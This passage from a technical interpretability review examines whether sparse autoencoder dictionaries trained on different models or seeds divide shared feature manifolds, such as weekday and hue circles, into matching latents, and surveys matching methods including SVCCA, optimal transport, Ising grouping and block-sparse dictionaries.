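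Hu and colleagues also conclude that the shared geometry cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics. Language models agreed with one another much more than with word2vec or GloVe, two word embeddings that learn from co-occurrence alone, and scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement. This qualifies the theory of Karkada and colleagues without contradicting it, because simple statistics can produce the loop of months while context accounts for much of the rest of the shared geometry. Part of the gap in agreement may also reflect different training text, since the word2vec vectors were trained on Google News.

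The figure of 0.7 is limited evidence for shared manifolds. The words were ordinary nouns and adjectives rather than points along a continuous feature, and CKA over 300 words can be high even if the models differ greatly on a small group such as the colours. The three Ministral models are also not independent, because Mistral AI made them by pruning and distilling a larger model. Their agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence that separately trained models agree.

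Separately trained language models therefore share much of their coarse geometry, probably including the loop of months and the curve of years. It is much less clear whether they also share the finer details that could determine the boundaries between latents.

### Matching latents by activation, then comparing the spaces

Lan and colleagues expected SAEs for different models to learn different latents with a similar overall arrangement. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart in the other model, then compared the arrangements of the paired decoder directions.

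The comparison used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds linear combinations of these axes that correlate across the paired latents, and averages the best correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all latents within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating one space changes neither measure, and SVCCA also tolerates stretching.

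Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B and found an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, against about 0.0004 for random pairs. This gap suggests that the best-aligned directions match well, while the full set of pairwise distances between latents matches only loosely. Middle layers generally matched best.

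These scores cover only the latent pairs that Lan and colleagues kept after filtering, typically about 20% of all pairs and only 7% for two Llama 3 models. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents had no word in common among the tokens that activated them most, and cases where several latents shared one partner.

Lan and colleagues selected latents that activate on calendar words and compared the resulting sets across models. Of the latents they compared, these come closest to representing a known manifold.

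| Models and layers | Calendar pairs | SVCCA | Same latents, randomly paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M layer 3, Pythia-160M layer 5 | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 1 2B layer 12, Gemma 2 2B layer 14 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The two models in each row evidently arrange their calendar latents in related ways, but the scores cannot show that the latents cover the same parts of the calendar. Suppose two models share a plain circle, and each dictionary divides it among eight evenly spaced latents, with one set shifted by half a tile from the other. If each latent is paired with its nearest clockwise neighbour in the other dictionary, one set of directions is an exact rotation of the other. SVCCA and RSA would then both give a perfect score, even though no latent covers the same arc as its partner.

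Filtering out shared partners hides the other kind of partial match, in which several narrow latents in one model's dictionary match the same wide latent in the other's. These matches arise when one dictionary has more latents on the circle, so the filter removes evidence that it divides the circle more finely. Lan and colleagues found that filtering raised the scores only slightly, so it does not explain the similarity of the spaces. Still, the method measures the arrangement of the latents far better than their boundaries.

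### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared the latents' activations directly. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2025, the average highest correlation is 0.725 for a Pythia trained with another seed (0.76 in the earlier version), 0.681 for Mamba (earlier 0.74), and 0.81 for new dictionaries (unchanged). In the ICLR version, 61% of the shortfall from a perfect score appears when only the dictionary changes.

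Individual latents varied widely around these averages. More than a quarter of the Pythia latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and for more than 60%, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the other Pythia model. Matching latents also tended to lie at similar relative depths. For example, a latent from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its partner near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The networks therefore appear to share many features, in roughly the same order across layers.

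Wang and colleagues found that correlations near 1 mostly belong to simple latents, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Latents for more abstract themes usually fell between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, one Pythia latent responds to "in" for places, its match in Mamba responds to "in" for both places and times, and their correlation is 0.68. Wang and colleagues explain that both latents in such pairs respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it. Because this could explain any low correlation, they could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture.

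Two latents that tile overlapping stretches of one manifold would share a theme but prefer different instances, such as dates in early spring and dates in late spring. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the complexity of latents, and found a weaker link between complexity and correlation when they compared two dictionaries for one network than when they compared dictionaries for different networks. If arbitrary tiling were the main reason complex latents match poorly, the link should be equally strong in both comparisons, since tiles can shift in both. The result suggests that differences between the networks, or between the ways their dictionaries group instances, are part of the explanation. However, the complexity scores are coarse, and Wang and colleagues did not separate latents that cover a continuous feature from those that do not.

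### The rotation between two networks

Two networks may represent the same features along different directions. This doesn't affect comparisons of activations, but it is a problem when a dictionary trained on one network is applied to another. An encoder trained on one network detects "April" along a particular direction, but in another network that direction may represent a mixture of unrelated features.

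McCann (2026), in the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested whether an SAE trained on one model can reconstruct the activations of another. The models were nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different network seeds, and a tiny Transformer that checks matching brackets. McCann first applied one copy's SAE directly to another copy's activations and measured the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. On Pythia, the averages at different layers ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and every layer from the second block onward had a negative score. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes analysis to rotate the second copy's activations onto the first copy's, without retraining the SAE, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

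This result makes sense, but it is evidence about the two copies' activations and does not show that dictionaries trained separately on each copy would match. Suppose both copies contain the same circle, and their dictionaries divide it into equal arcs that are offset by half an arc. After the rotation, the first dictionary reconstructs the second copy's circle as well as the first's, although its latents still cover different arcs from those of the second dictionary.

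A high score after rotation may be weak evidence even about the activations. In a control, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with the same SAE. A high score could therefore result from little more than the rotation aligning the two copies' directions of high and low variance, even if the copies share no individual feature or curved shape.

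McCann also reports that the decoder directions of the Pythia dictionaries matched across copies before any alignment, with an average highest cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between two 512-dimensional spaces, which would typically leave even the closest of 16,384 directions with a cosine of only about 0.17 with a given latent. The dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about Gemma Scope's shared starting seed. McCann does not explain the high cosines, so they should not count as evidence that the networks learned the same features.

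McCann's test also does not fully support the claim that the rotations are uniformly random. It compared the eigenvalue angles of each rotation with those of random rotations and gave a p-value of 1.000. The test assumes independent samples, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are spread more evenly than independent points would be. A p-value near 1 is therefore expected and cannot be read in the usual way.

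McCann released the code, set acceptance thresholds in advance and disclosed several failures. Aligning the weights of two copies failed by a factor of about 280, and predictions of how an intervention would affect another copy correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects, against a target of 0.99. However, the post describes one behavioural test as passed although it missed its threshold. The finding that direct transfer fails is fairly reliable, since the mathematics of rotated spaces would lead us to expect it. The stronger claims need replication because they come from one researcher and two small models.

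Model stitching is a stricter test of alignment than reconstruction. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained layer, often a linear map, and measures how well the combined network performs. Good performance shows that the later layers can use the translated activations. To test whether the networks share a manifold, one could move an activation around the circle in the first network and check whether the output of the second changes accordingly. However, a flexible connecting layer can compensate for real differences between the networks. Like the rotation, stitching also doesn't show how a separate dictionary would divide the circle.

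### One dictionary for several models

Joint training avoids the matching problem by giving all the models the same latents. The crosscoder, which Gorton adapted to rotated images, can do this if each latent has one activation and a separate decoder direction for each model. For two models with activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ on the same input, a typical form is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A z + c_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B z + c_B.$$

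The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty. Lan and colleagues mention crosscoders alongside the universal SAEs that Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025. A universal SAE gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses one shared set of latents. The latent values computed from one model's activations must reconstruct every model's activations. SharedSAE, from Ognev and colleagues, extends the comparison to language models with different tokenizers.

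All of these designs impose one division on the models they cover. Suppose two models both represent the weekday circle, but in different planes and at different angles, and a crosscoder has eight latents for it. Each latent has a single activation $z_i$ shared by both models, so it must be active on the same arc in both. The decoders $D_A$ and $D_B$ account for the different planes and angles.

If the circle is symmetric, rotating all eight arcs by the same angle gives another crosscoder with the same loss. A second training run could therefore produce a different division, again shared by both models. If each model had its own separately trained dictionary, the arcs would be positioned separately in each. A jointly trained dictionary can't be used to measure how far apart those positions would be, because it has a single set of arcs for both models.

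Comparing the joint dictionary's reconstruction error with that of separate dictionaries of the same size and sparsity would be more informative than measuring agreement within the joint dictionary. If both circles are symmetric, sharing one division does not increase the error. If the circles have dense stretches in different places, each model has its own best boundaries, and a shared division raises the error for at least one of them. A small increase would show that one division can work for both models, but not that training separate dictionaries would produce it.

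Joint dictionaries can also exaggerate differences between models. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may split one concept into two model-specific latents because each model responds more strongly to different instances of it. On a circle, one latent could represent an arc mainly in the first model, and another a slightly shifted arc mainly in the second. Someone who looked only at the norms of the decoder vectors would then conclude that each model had a feature the other lacked.

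### A direct test

No published study appears to have trained independent dictionaries on two separately trained networks and compared which arcs of the same known manifold their latents cover. Existing studies supply most of what such a comparison needs. Curve orientation would be a good feature to start with, because researchers can show the same drawn curves to any image classifier, and InceptionV1 and VGG19 both have curve-detecting neurons. In language models, hue would be better than weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays lie at separate points in Llama.

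The test would first compare the shapes that curve activations form in each network. The researcher would record each network's activations for curves at, say, 720 angles, fit a rotation that aligns the networks' activations on half of the angles, and measure the remaining error on the other half. The results of Fu and colleagues show that the researcher would also need to check that the angle can be read from individual activations, using many curves of different sizes and contrasts. Without these checks, a later mismatch between latents could be due to the networks representing curves differently.

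Next, the researcher trains about ten dictionaries on each network, using the same design, size and sparsity but independent seeds. The training data should be ordinary photographs, because drawings spaced evenly around the circle would add a symmetry that the networks' normal activations may lack. Adding a second InceptionV1 trained from a new seed would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changing the architecture, as in the comparisons by Wang and colleagues.

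The angle of the drawn curve then serves as a common coordinate. For every latent, the researcher plots activation against angle and notes where its arc begins, ends and has its centre. If a dictionary has $n$ roughly evenly spaced latents with centres $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, its offset $\varphi$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{i n\theta_j} = r\,e^{i n\varphi},$$

where $r$ is close to 1 if the spacing is nearly even. Two dictionaries with the same offset and the same $n$ have the same tiling, however the researcher numbers their latents. When $n$ differs, one has to compare the edges of the arcs and the share of each narrow arc that lies within a wider one.

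Ten dictionaries would be enough to detect a strong preference for particular boundary positions. If eight latents can start anywhere, their offsets $\varphi$ are spread evenly over 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 13 degrees. The average of $e^{8i\varphi}$ over ten dictionaries would then have a magnitude above about 0.55 only 5% of the time. For a bell-shaped spread of offsets, a magnitude of 0.55 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 degrees, so the test could usually detect a preference if the standard deviation were clearly below 8 degrees.

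| Shapes in the two networks | Arcs within one network | Arcs between networks | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Align | Vary | Vary equally | The dictionaries divide a shared shape arbitrarily |
| Align | Agree | Agree | Shared details of the shape or data fix the boundaries |
| Align | Agree | Differ | Small differences between the networks fix different boundaries |
| Do not align | Either | Differ | The networks represent the feature differently |

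Dilution would complicate the analysis because many overlapping latents may have no clear edges. The researcher could then compare the full curves of activation against angle, rotating one network's curves through every offset. If the true offset gave no better agreement than the others, the two dictionaries would have no particular alignment. A crosscoder trained on both networks would be a useful control, because its arcs must coincide and any measured difference would come from the method.

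## Methods that match or learn groups of latents

If dictionaries differ because they divide the same shapes at different places, comparing groups of latents instead of single latents should remove much of the mismatch. Dictionaries that learn whole shapes should match even better, because they don't divide the shapes into arcs. Recent methods, mostly developed for other purposes, make it possible to test both predictions.

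### Sharing one latent among several counterparts

One-to-one assignment gives a latent a single partner, even when two latents of the other dictionary divide its activity between them. The optimal transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues has no such limit. Each latent has a weight, equal to its share of the dictionary's activation energy:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^2]},$$

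where $h_j$ is the activation of latent $j$. The weights $b_k$ of the second dictionary follow the same formula. Moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ has a cost of

$$c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk}),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity. The cost is 0 if the two activations are always proportional and 2 if the latents are never active together.

A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$, the weight that moves from $j$ to $k$. Row $j$ must add up to $a_j$ and column $k$ to $b_k$. The method picks the table that minimises

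$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}.$$

The first sum is the transport cost, which measures how much the two dictionaries differ. The second favours plans that spread each latent's weight widely, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly. The fraction of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

Suppose one dictionary has a latent for the weekend, with equal energy on Saturdays and Sundays, and the other has a separate latent for each day. The weekend latent has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, with each day's latent. One-to-one matching would leave either Saturday or Sunday unmatched, and a threshold of 0.75 would reject both pairs. The transport plan sends half of the weekend latent's weight to each day's latent, so all of the weight is matched. In general, a latent that covers a share $s$ of the original latent's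 energy receives a fraction $s$ of its weight and has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ with it. If the original latent is split into ten equal pieces, each similarity falls to 0.32, but the fractions still add up to 1.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove this only for a problem that contains just the split latent and its pieces, where the row and column totals allow only one plan. In a full dictionary, the plan could assign some of the same weight to other latents.

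The fractions are harder to interpret when two tilings are offset. Suppose two dictionaries each divide a circle into eight 45-degree arcs, with one active latent at a time, and one dictionary is shifted by 10 degrees. Each latent shares 78% of its arc with the nearer counterpart and 22% with the next one. The activation similarities are 0.79 and 0.21, so the optimal plan sends all the weight to the nearer latent. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that latent receives more than 99.9% of the weight. When the shift is exactly half an arc, both counterparts are equally similar, and only the spreading term makes the split even.

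When seven arcs are matched with five and the two tilings share one edge, every plan that minimises only the cost moves some weight between latents that are never active together. The fractions therefore describe a low-cost allocation and can differ from the share of an arc that two latents have in common. The cost still reflects the offset between tilings, since it is 0.43 in the example with a 10-degree shift and 0 for identical tilings.

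### Testing a whole group

The same plan can compare groups. If $I$ contains the weekday latents of one dictionary and $J$ those of the other, the fraction of the first group's weight that stays within the topic is

$$\theta_{I,J} = \frac{\sum_{j\in I,\,k\in J}P_{jk}}{\sum_{j\in I}a_j}.$$

Moving weight from one weekday latent to another within $J$ does not change $\theta_{I,J}$. If two dictionaries differ only in how they divide the circle, this fraction should be close to 1 in both directions, while many pairs of individual latents have low similarity.

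A high $\theta_{I,J}$ would need a baseline, because larger groups tend to have higher values. If $I$ and $J$ are the entire dictionaries, $\theta_{I,J}$ is always 1. The weekday latents could be compared with random groups of the same total weight, and with groups of latents for unrelated words, such as first names, that do not lie on a curve. A high value for the weekday latents would suggest a shared shape only if it exceeded the values for both kinds of group.

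A low value would also need careful interpretation, because two accurate descriptions of the same circle can have different energies. If eight latents cover a unit circle and only one is active at a time, their squared activations sum to 0.95 on average. If the two nearest latents instead reconstruct each point exactly, the average sum is 0.73, because their directions overlap and each needs less activation. When the dictionaries are otherwise alike and the circle is a small part of the total, nearly a quarter of the first group's weight has to go to latents unrelated to the circle. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that when both dictionaries fall into paired groups, the weight that crosses between different pairs is at least half the sum of the differences in group weight.

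### Transport on four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues studied the smallest model, TinyStories-1M, in most detail. They trained five TopK SAEs, each with 64 latents and a different seed, and compared them on stories about animals and stories about families. The average transport cost was 1.03 for animals and 1.05 for families, on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of this cost comes from the spreading term, which keeps the cost above zero even when a dictionary is compared with itself.

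The difference between the topics is small but consistent. With 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of dictionaries matched less closely on the family stories. How well two fixed dictionaries match therefore depends on the text used to compare them. This particular difference did not carry over to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or TinyStories-33M, where the confidence intervals from ten seeds all included zero.

In those three larger models, most of the mismatch lay outside the strongest latents. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents by their energy on neutral text. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. This fits the finding in GPT-2 that latents which rarely reappear are active less often. These results don't show whether the weak latents are tiles, because dividing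 a common manifold finely also produces low-energy latents.

None of these experiments isolates a manifold. The topics come from word lists, and the groups come from a ranking by energy. The partial match between two latents for "mom", "dad" and "my" does not necessarily mean that they divide a feature. The match covers 98.75% of the first latent's weight and 54.76% of the second's, so the second has 1.8 times the weight of the first, and the first could have covered at most 55.5% of it. Two latents with the same pattern of activity would give the same result if the second had a larger share of the energy.

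The plan can also look the same for absorption, as the same study models it, and for an arc cut into pieces. Suppose a "lion" latent takes 30% of the energy from a general latent for words starting with L. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the plan sends 70% of the original latent's weight to the general latent and 30% to the "lion" latent. It gives the same fractions for an arc cut into pieces of 70% and 30%. Telling the two cases apart would require checking which inputs activate the latents.

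A test on weekdays or hues could use the method almost unchanged, but it would need many dictionaries. With five seeds on TinyStories-1M, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much standard error as the choice of documents. The method's confidence intervals were also unreliable in a simulation where a few rare documents had a large effect, as could easily happen with a feature such as hexadecimal colour codes.

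### Finding the groups

Comparing groups requires knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups with the same model of on/off patterns that they use to tell capture from tiling. It is an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ is on and −1 when it is off, the probability of a pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

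Here $h_i$ is a bias that accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between latents $i$ and $j$. In the transport formulas, $h_j$ denotes an activation instead.

With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both are on, $p_{00}$ that both are off, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ that only one is on. Then

$$J = \frac14\log\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}},$$

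which is zero if the latents are independent. Suppose two latents act as axes for the weekday circle, so that both are active for most days and neither is active elsewhere. Then $p_{11}$ is large and the coupling is positive. If one latent covers Monday and the other covers Thursday, they are almost never on together, and the coupling is strongly negative. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the strength of their couplings, whatever the sign.

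They compared this with four other measures, using the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) in Llama-3.1-8B. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the chance that one latent is active given that the other is) separated the concepts most cleanly. Decoder similarity and the Pearson correlation of activations did not recover the groups.

It makes sense that decoder similarity fails for shapes that bend through many dimensions. When eight latents cover a plain circle, neighbouring decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, but on the loop with four equal harmonics, the cosine is −0.25. Engels and colleagues found flat weekday circles by searching for latents with similar decoder directions, and that search could miss such a loop entirely.

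However, the comparison covers only nine latents and may not have tested the hardest case, a clean tiling. There, latents for different arcs have a conditional co-activation near zero, just like latents for unrelated concepts. Conditional co-activation worked about as well as the Ising model, so the chosen latents probably overlapped. The Ising model should outperform it most when latents exclude each other.

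Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect for rare latents. Unstable latents in GPT-2 are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens. Two independent latents with that frequency would be active together only about three times in a million tokens, so finding no overlap would be weak evidence of a negative coupling. Exclusion also occurs without any manifold. For example, latents for "cat" and "table" rarely respond to the same token.

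Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless obtained sensible groups from a whole dictionary, a BatchTopK SAE for Llama. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. For days and colours, projecting the activations onto the span of a group's decoder directions showed the shape more clearly than plotting the latents' activations. Groups from two dictionaries might therefore be easier to compare by their spans than by their individual latents.

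They warn that the grouping is unreliable when latents have mixed selectivity, meaning that one latent responds to parts of several concepts. Such a latent is coupled to more than one group, so it can merge them or end up in the wrong one. They regard grouping after training as a workaround until better dictionaries exist. Grouping errors would seriously affect comparisons between dictionaries, because the algorithm could assign mixed latents to different groups even when two dictionaries represent the same shape. They searched for new groups in only one dictionary, so their results don't show whether the same groups would appear with another seed.

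### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel and colleagues avoid the search by fixing the groups before training. Their block-sparse featurizers reconstruct an activation as

$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates. The length $\|z_g\|$ determines whether the block is active, and the coordinates give a position inside it. They can be negative, so two directions are enough for a whole circle.

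The design follows from a simple statistical model. Suppose each block is usually absent, and when present is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-zD\|^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}).$$

Once a block is active, its position costs nothing extra. This removes the incentive to tile that an ordinary limit on active latents creates.

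Finding the exact minimum is too expensive in practice. Fel and colleagues built three approximations, all with a linear encoder:

| Variant | Encoder and decoder | Which blocks are active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | Trained separately | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | Encoder is the decoder's transpose times one learned number; directions within a block are perpendicular | The $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
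| Group Lasso | Trained separately, with a penalty on the sum of block norms | Every block whose norm exceeds its learned threshold |

The Group Lasso variant also shrinks the blocks that remain, multiplying $z_g$ by $1-\theta_g/\|z_g\|$, where $\theta_g$ is the threshold.

#### The test on known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the blocks on a harder version of the 48-manifold synthetic benchmark. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each input was a sum of points from four shapes. The shapes' ambient dimensions add up to about 237, so their subspaces must overlap.

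The score for each shape is the fraction of its variance reconstructed by the block whose activity best predicted when the shape was present. The three variants averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. A least-squares fit that was given the set of active subspaces reached 0.99. A TopK SAE averaged about 0.53 when allowed as many latents for each shape as the shape had ambient dimensions. A mixture model that assigns each activation to one region reached only 0.38, because a sum of four shapes does not lie in any single region.

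The blocks' scores are strong evidence that they can recover whole shapes, but the gap between their scores and the SAE's may overstate the harm from tiling. If the SAE's activations were non-negative, one latent could reconstruct at most half the variance of a centred segment, and two latents could reconstruct less than 75% of the variance of a centred circle. These limits would largely explain the SAE's average of about 0.53. But Fel and colleagues also describe this SAE as their Vanilla variant with blocks of one direction, which would allow negative values. In that case, if the SAE had reconstructed every segment perfectly, its average on the curved shapes would have been only 0.06. It more likely did poorly on many segments too, which curvature cannot explain.

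#### What a block leaves open

A block that holds a whole circle removes the choice of arcs but not the choice of axes, since rotating the axes and the coordinates together leaves the block's contribution unchanged. Within one network, this freedom need not affect matching, because a researcher can compare the contributions or the subspaces directly. If the directions within each block are perpendicular and have length one, a suitable measure for blocks $D$ and $D'$ is

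$$\frac1b\|D\,D'^\top\|_F^2 .$$

It is 1 when the two blocks span the same subspace, and it averages $b/d$ for random $b$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. For blocks of three directions in 768 dimensions, this chance level is 0.004.

The coordinates still need a convention. Fel and colleagues apply PCA to a block's contributions and use the resulting axes in order of variance. This works when the variances differ, but on an evenly filled circle both axes have the same variance, so PCA does not fix the angle. One then needs known inputs, such as Monday and Tuesday, to fix the zero point and the direction.

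The choice of block size matters more. Reconstruction always improved with larger blocks, so Fel and colleagues compared sizes by the number of bits needed to describe activations of DINOv3, an image model, at a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing 64 of 16,384 separate latents takes about 600. For the Grassmannian variant, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description, and the best size fell as the dictionary grew. The best sizes for the other variants were somewhat different. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular size.

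They also conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average, because blocks with 16 directions had a stable rank between two and four. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest axis, so weaker directions add little to it. Effective rank, which depends on the whole spread of variances, was about 10 for the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants in the same study. The number of dimensions a concept needs therefore depends heavily on whether its weaker directions matter.

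No single block size can suit every feature, and a poor choice can make the division of features arbitrary again. Blocks of three directions would be too small for InceptionV1's curve loop, but larger blocks can combine features. A block of four, for example, has room for two circles, so one run could group weekdays with months and another could group weekdays with hours. The two weekday blocks would then match only partly.

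Fel and colleagues did not measure agreement between seeds or between models. The closest evidence comes from Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment, in which blocks matched nearly one-to-one. This is what we would expect if whole shapes are easier to reproduce than tiles, but the experiment used synthetic data.

Such a test would be easy to set up for DINOv3. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models with the sun at different positions and found one block whose norm followed the brightness and another that tracked the amount of shadow. One could use the same images to check whether blocks from another seed respond to the same changes, by comparing the blocks at each sun position. The test may be harder for language models, because Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks do not match the structure of those models' activations.

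### Pooling several dictionaries

A different approach keeps individual latents but tries to make them reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues took several GPT-2 dictionaries trained from different seeds and went through their latents in order, adding each one to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there was below 0.7. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 pooled latents that reappeared most often across the source dictionaries and trained it on about two million tokens.

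The pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source dictionaries. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random directions and had the same short training. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the pooled dictionary scored 0.850 on how well automatic explanations predicted its latents, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove selected latents and measure the effect.

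Reproducible latents can therefore make up a good dictionary, but this does not show that they mark natural divisions. On a plain circle, any direction reappears in every dictionary that has at least four evenly spaced latents. If each source dictionary has eight, the cosine between neighbours is 0.71, so the pooling rule treats them as duplicates and keeps only four or five directions. All of these reappear in every source dictionary, but their positions depend mainly on which dictionary came first.

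The rule also gives an odd result on the loop with four equal harmonics. It keeps all eight latents of the first dictionary, then all eight from the first later dictionary whose tiles lie near the middle of the gaps. Every further latent on the loop counts as a duplicate, so the pool ends up with 16 latents from two runs. Each of the 16 has a reappearance rate of about 75%. That rate would probably be high enough for selection, since the selected latents in the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show had rates as low as about 30%.

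Suppose a second pool, built from entirely different runs, also has 16 latents on the loop, but at other angles. Each pool has a latent within about 14 degrees of every point on the loop, and two latents match if they are within 16.9 degrees of each other. Every latent in one pool therefore has a match in the other before any further training, even though the two pools divide the loop at different places. Pooling can raise the matching score just by placing latents more densely.

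The brief training also reduced stability somewhat, because it moved some latents towards less reproducible directions. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the pool draws on several completed training runs, so its good results do not mean that a single run could be equally stable without a trade-off.

### Anchoring latents to the data

Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025, using vision models. These SAEs restrict the latents during training. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the method as tying each latent to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the training data. When they tried it on text activations, they could not get competitive reconstruction and left it out of their comparison.

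Anchoring should make dictionaries more alike whether or not the data contain natural boundaries. If two runs must keep their latents near the same eight points on a circle, their latents will divide the circle in matching ways. That agreement would be a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. Training one dictionary jointly on several models also imposes a common division on them. Such conventions can be useful because they let researchers give latents the same labels in every run, but the labels would not show where the network itself separates one value from the next.

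To help tell the two cases apart, a researcher could change the convention, either by deriving the archetypes from different samples of the data or by building pools from separate sets of runs, and compare where each latent starts and stops being active. If a language model represents weekdays as seven separate points and the dictionary has seven latents for them, these boundaries should stay in the gaps between days each time. If the feature fills a circle evenly, the boundaries should move when the archetypes or the pooled runs change.
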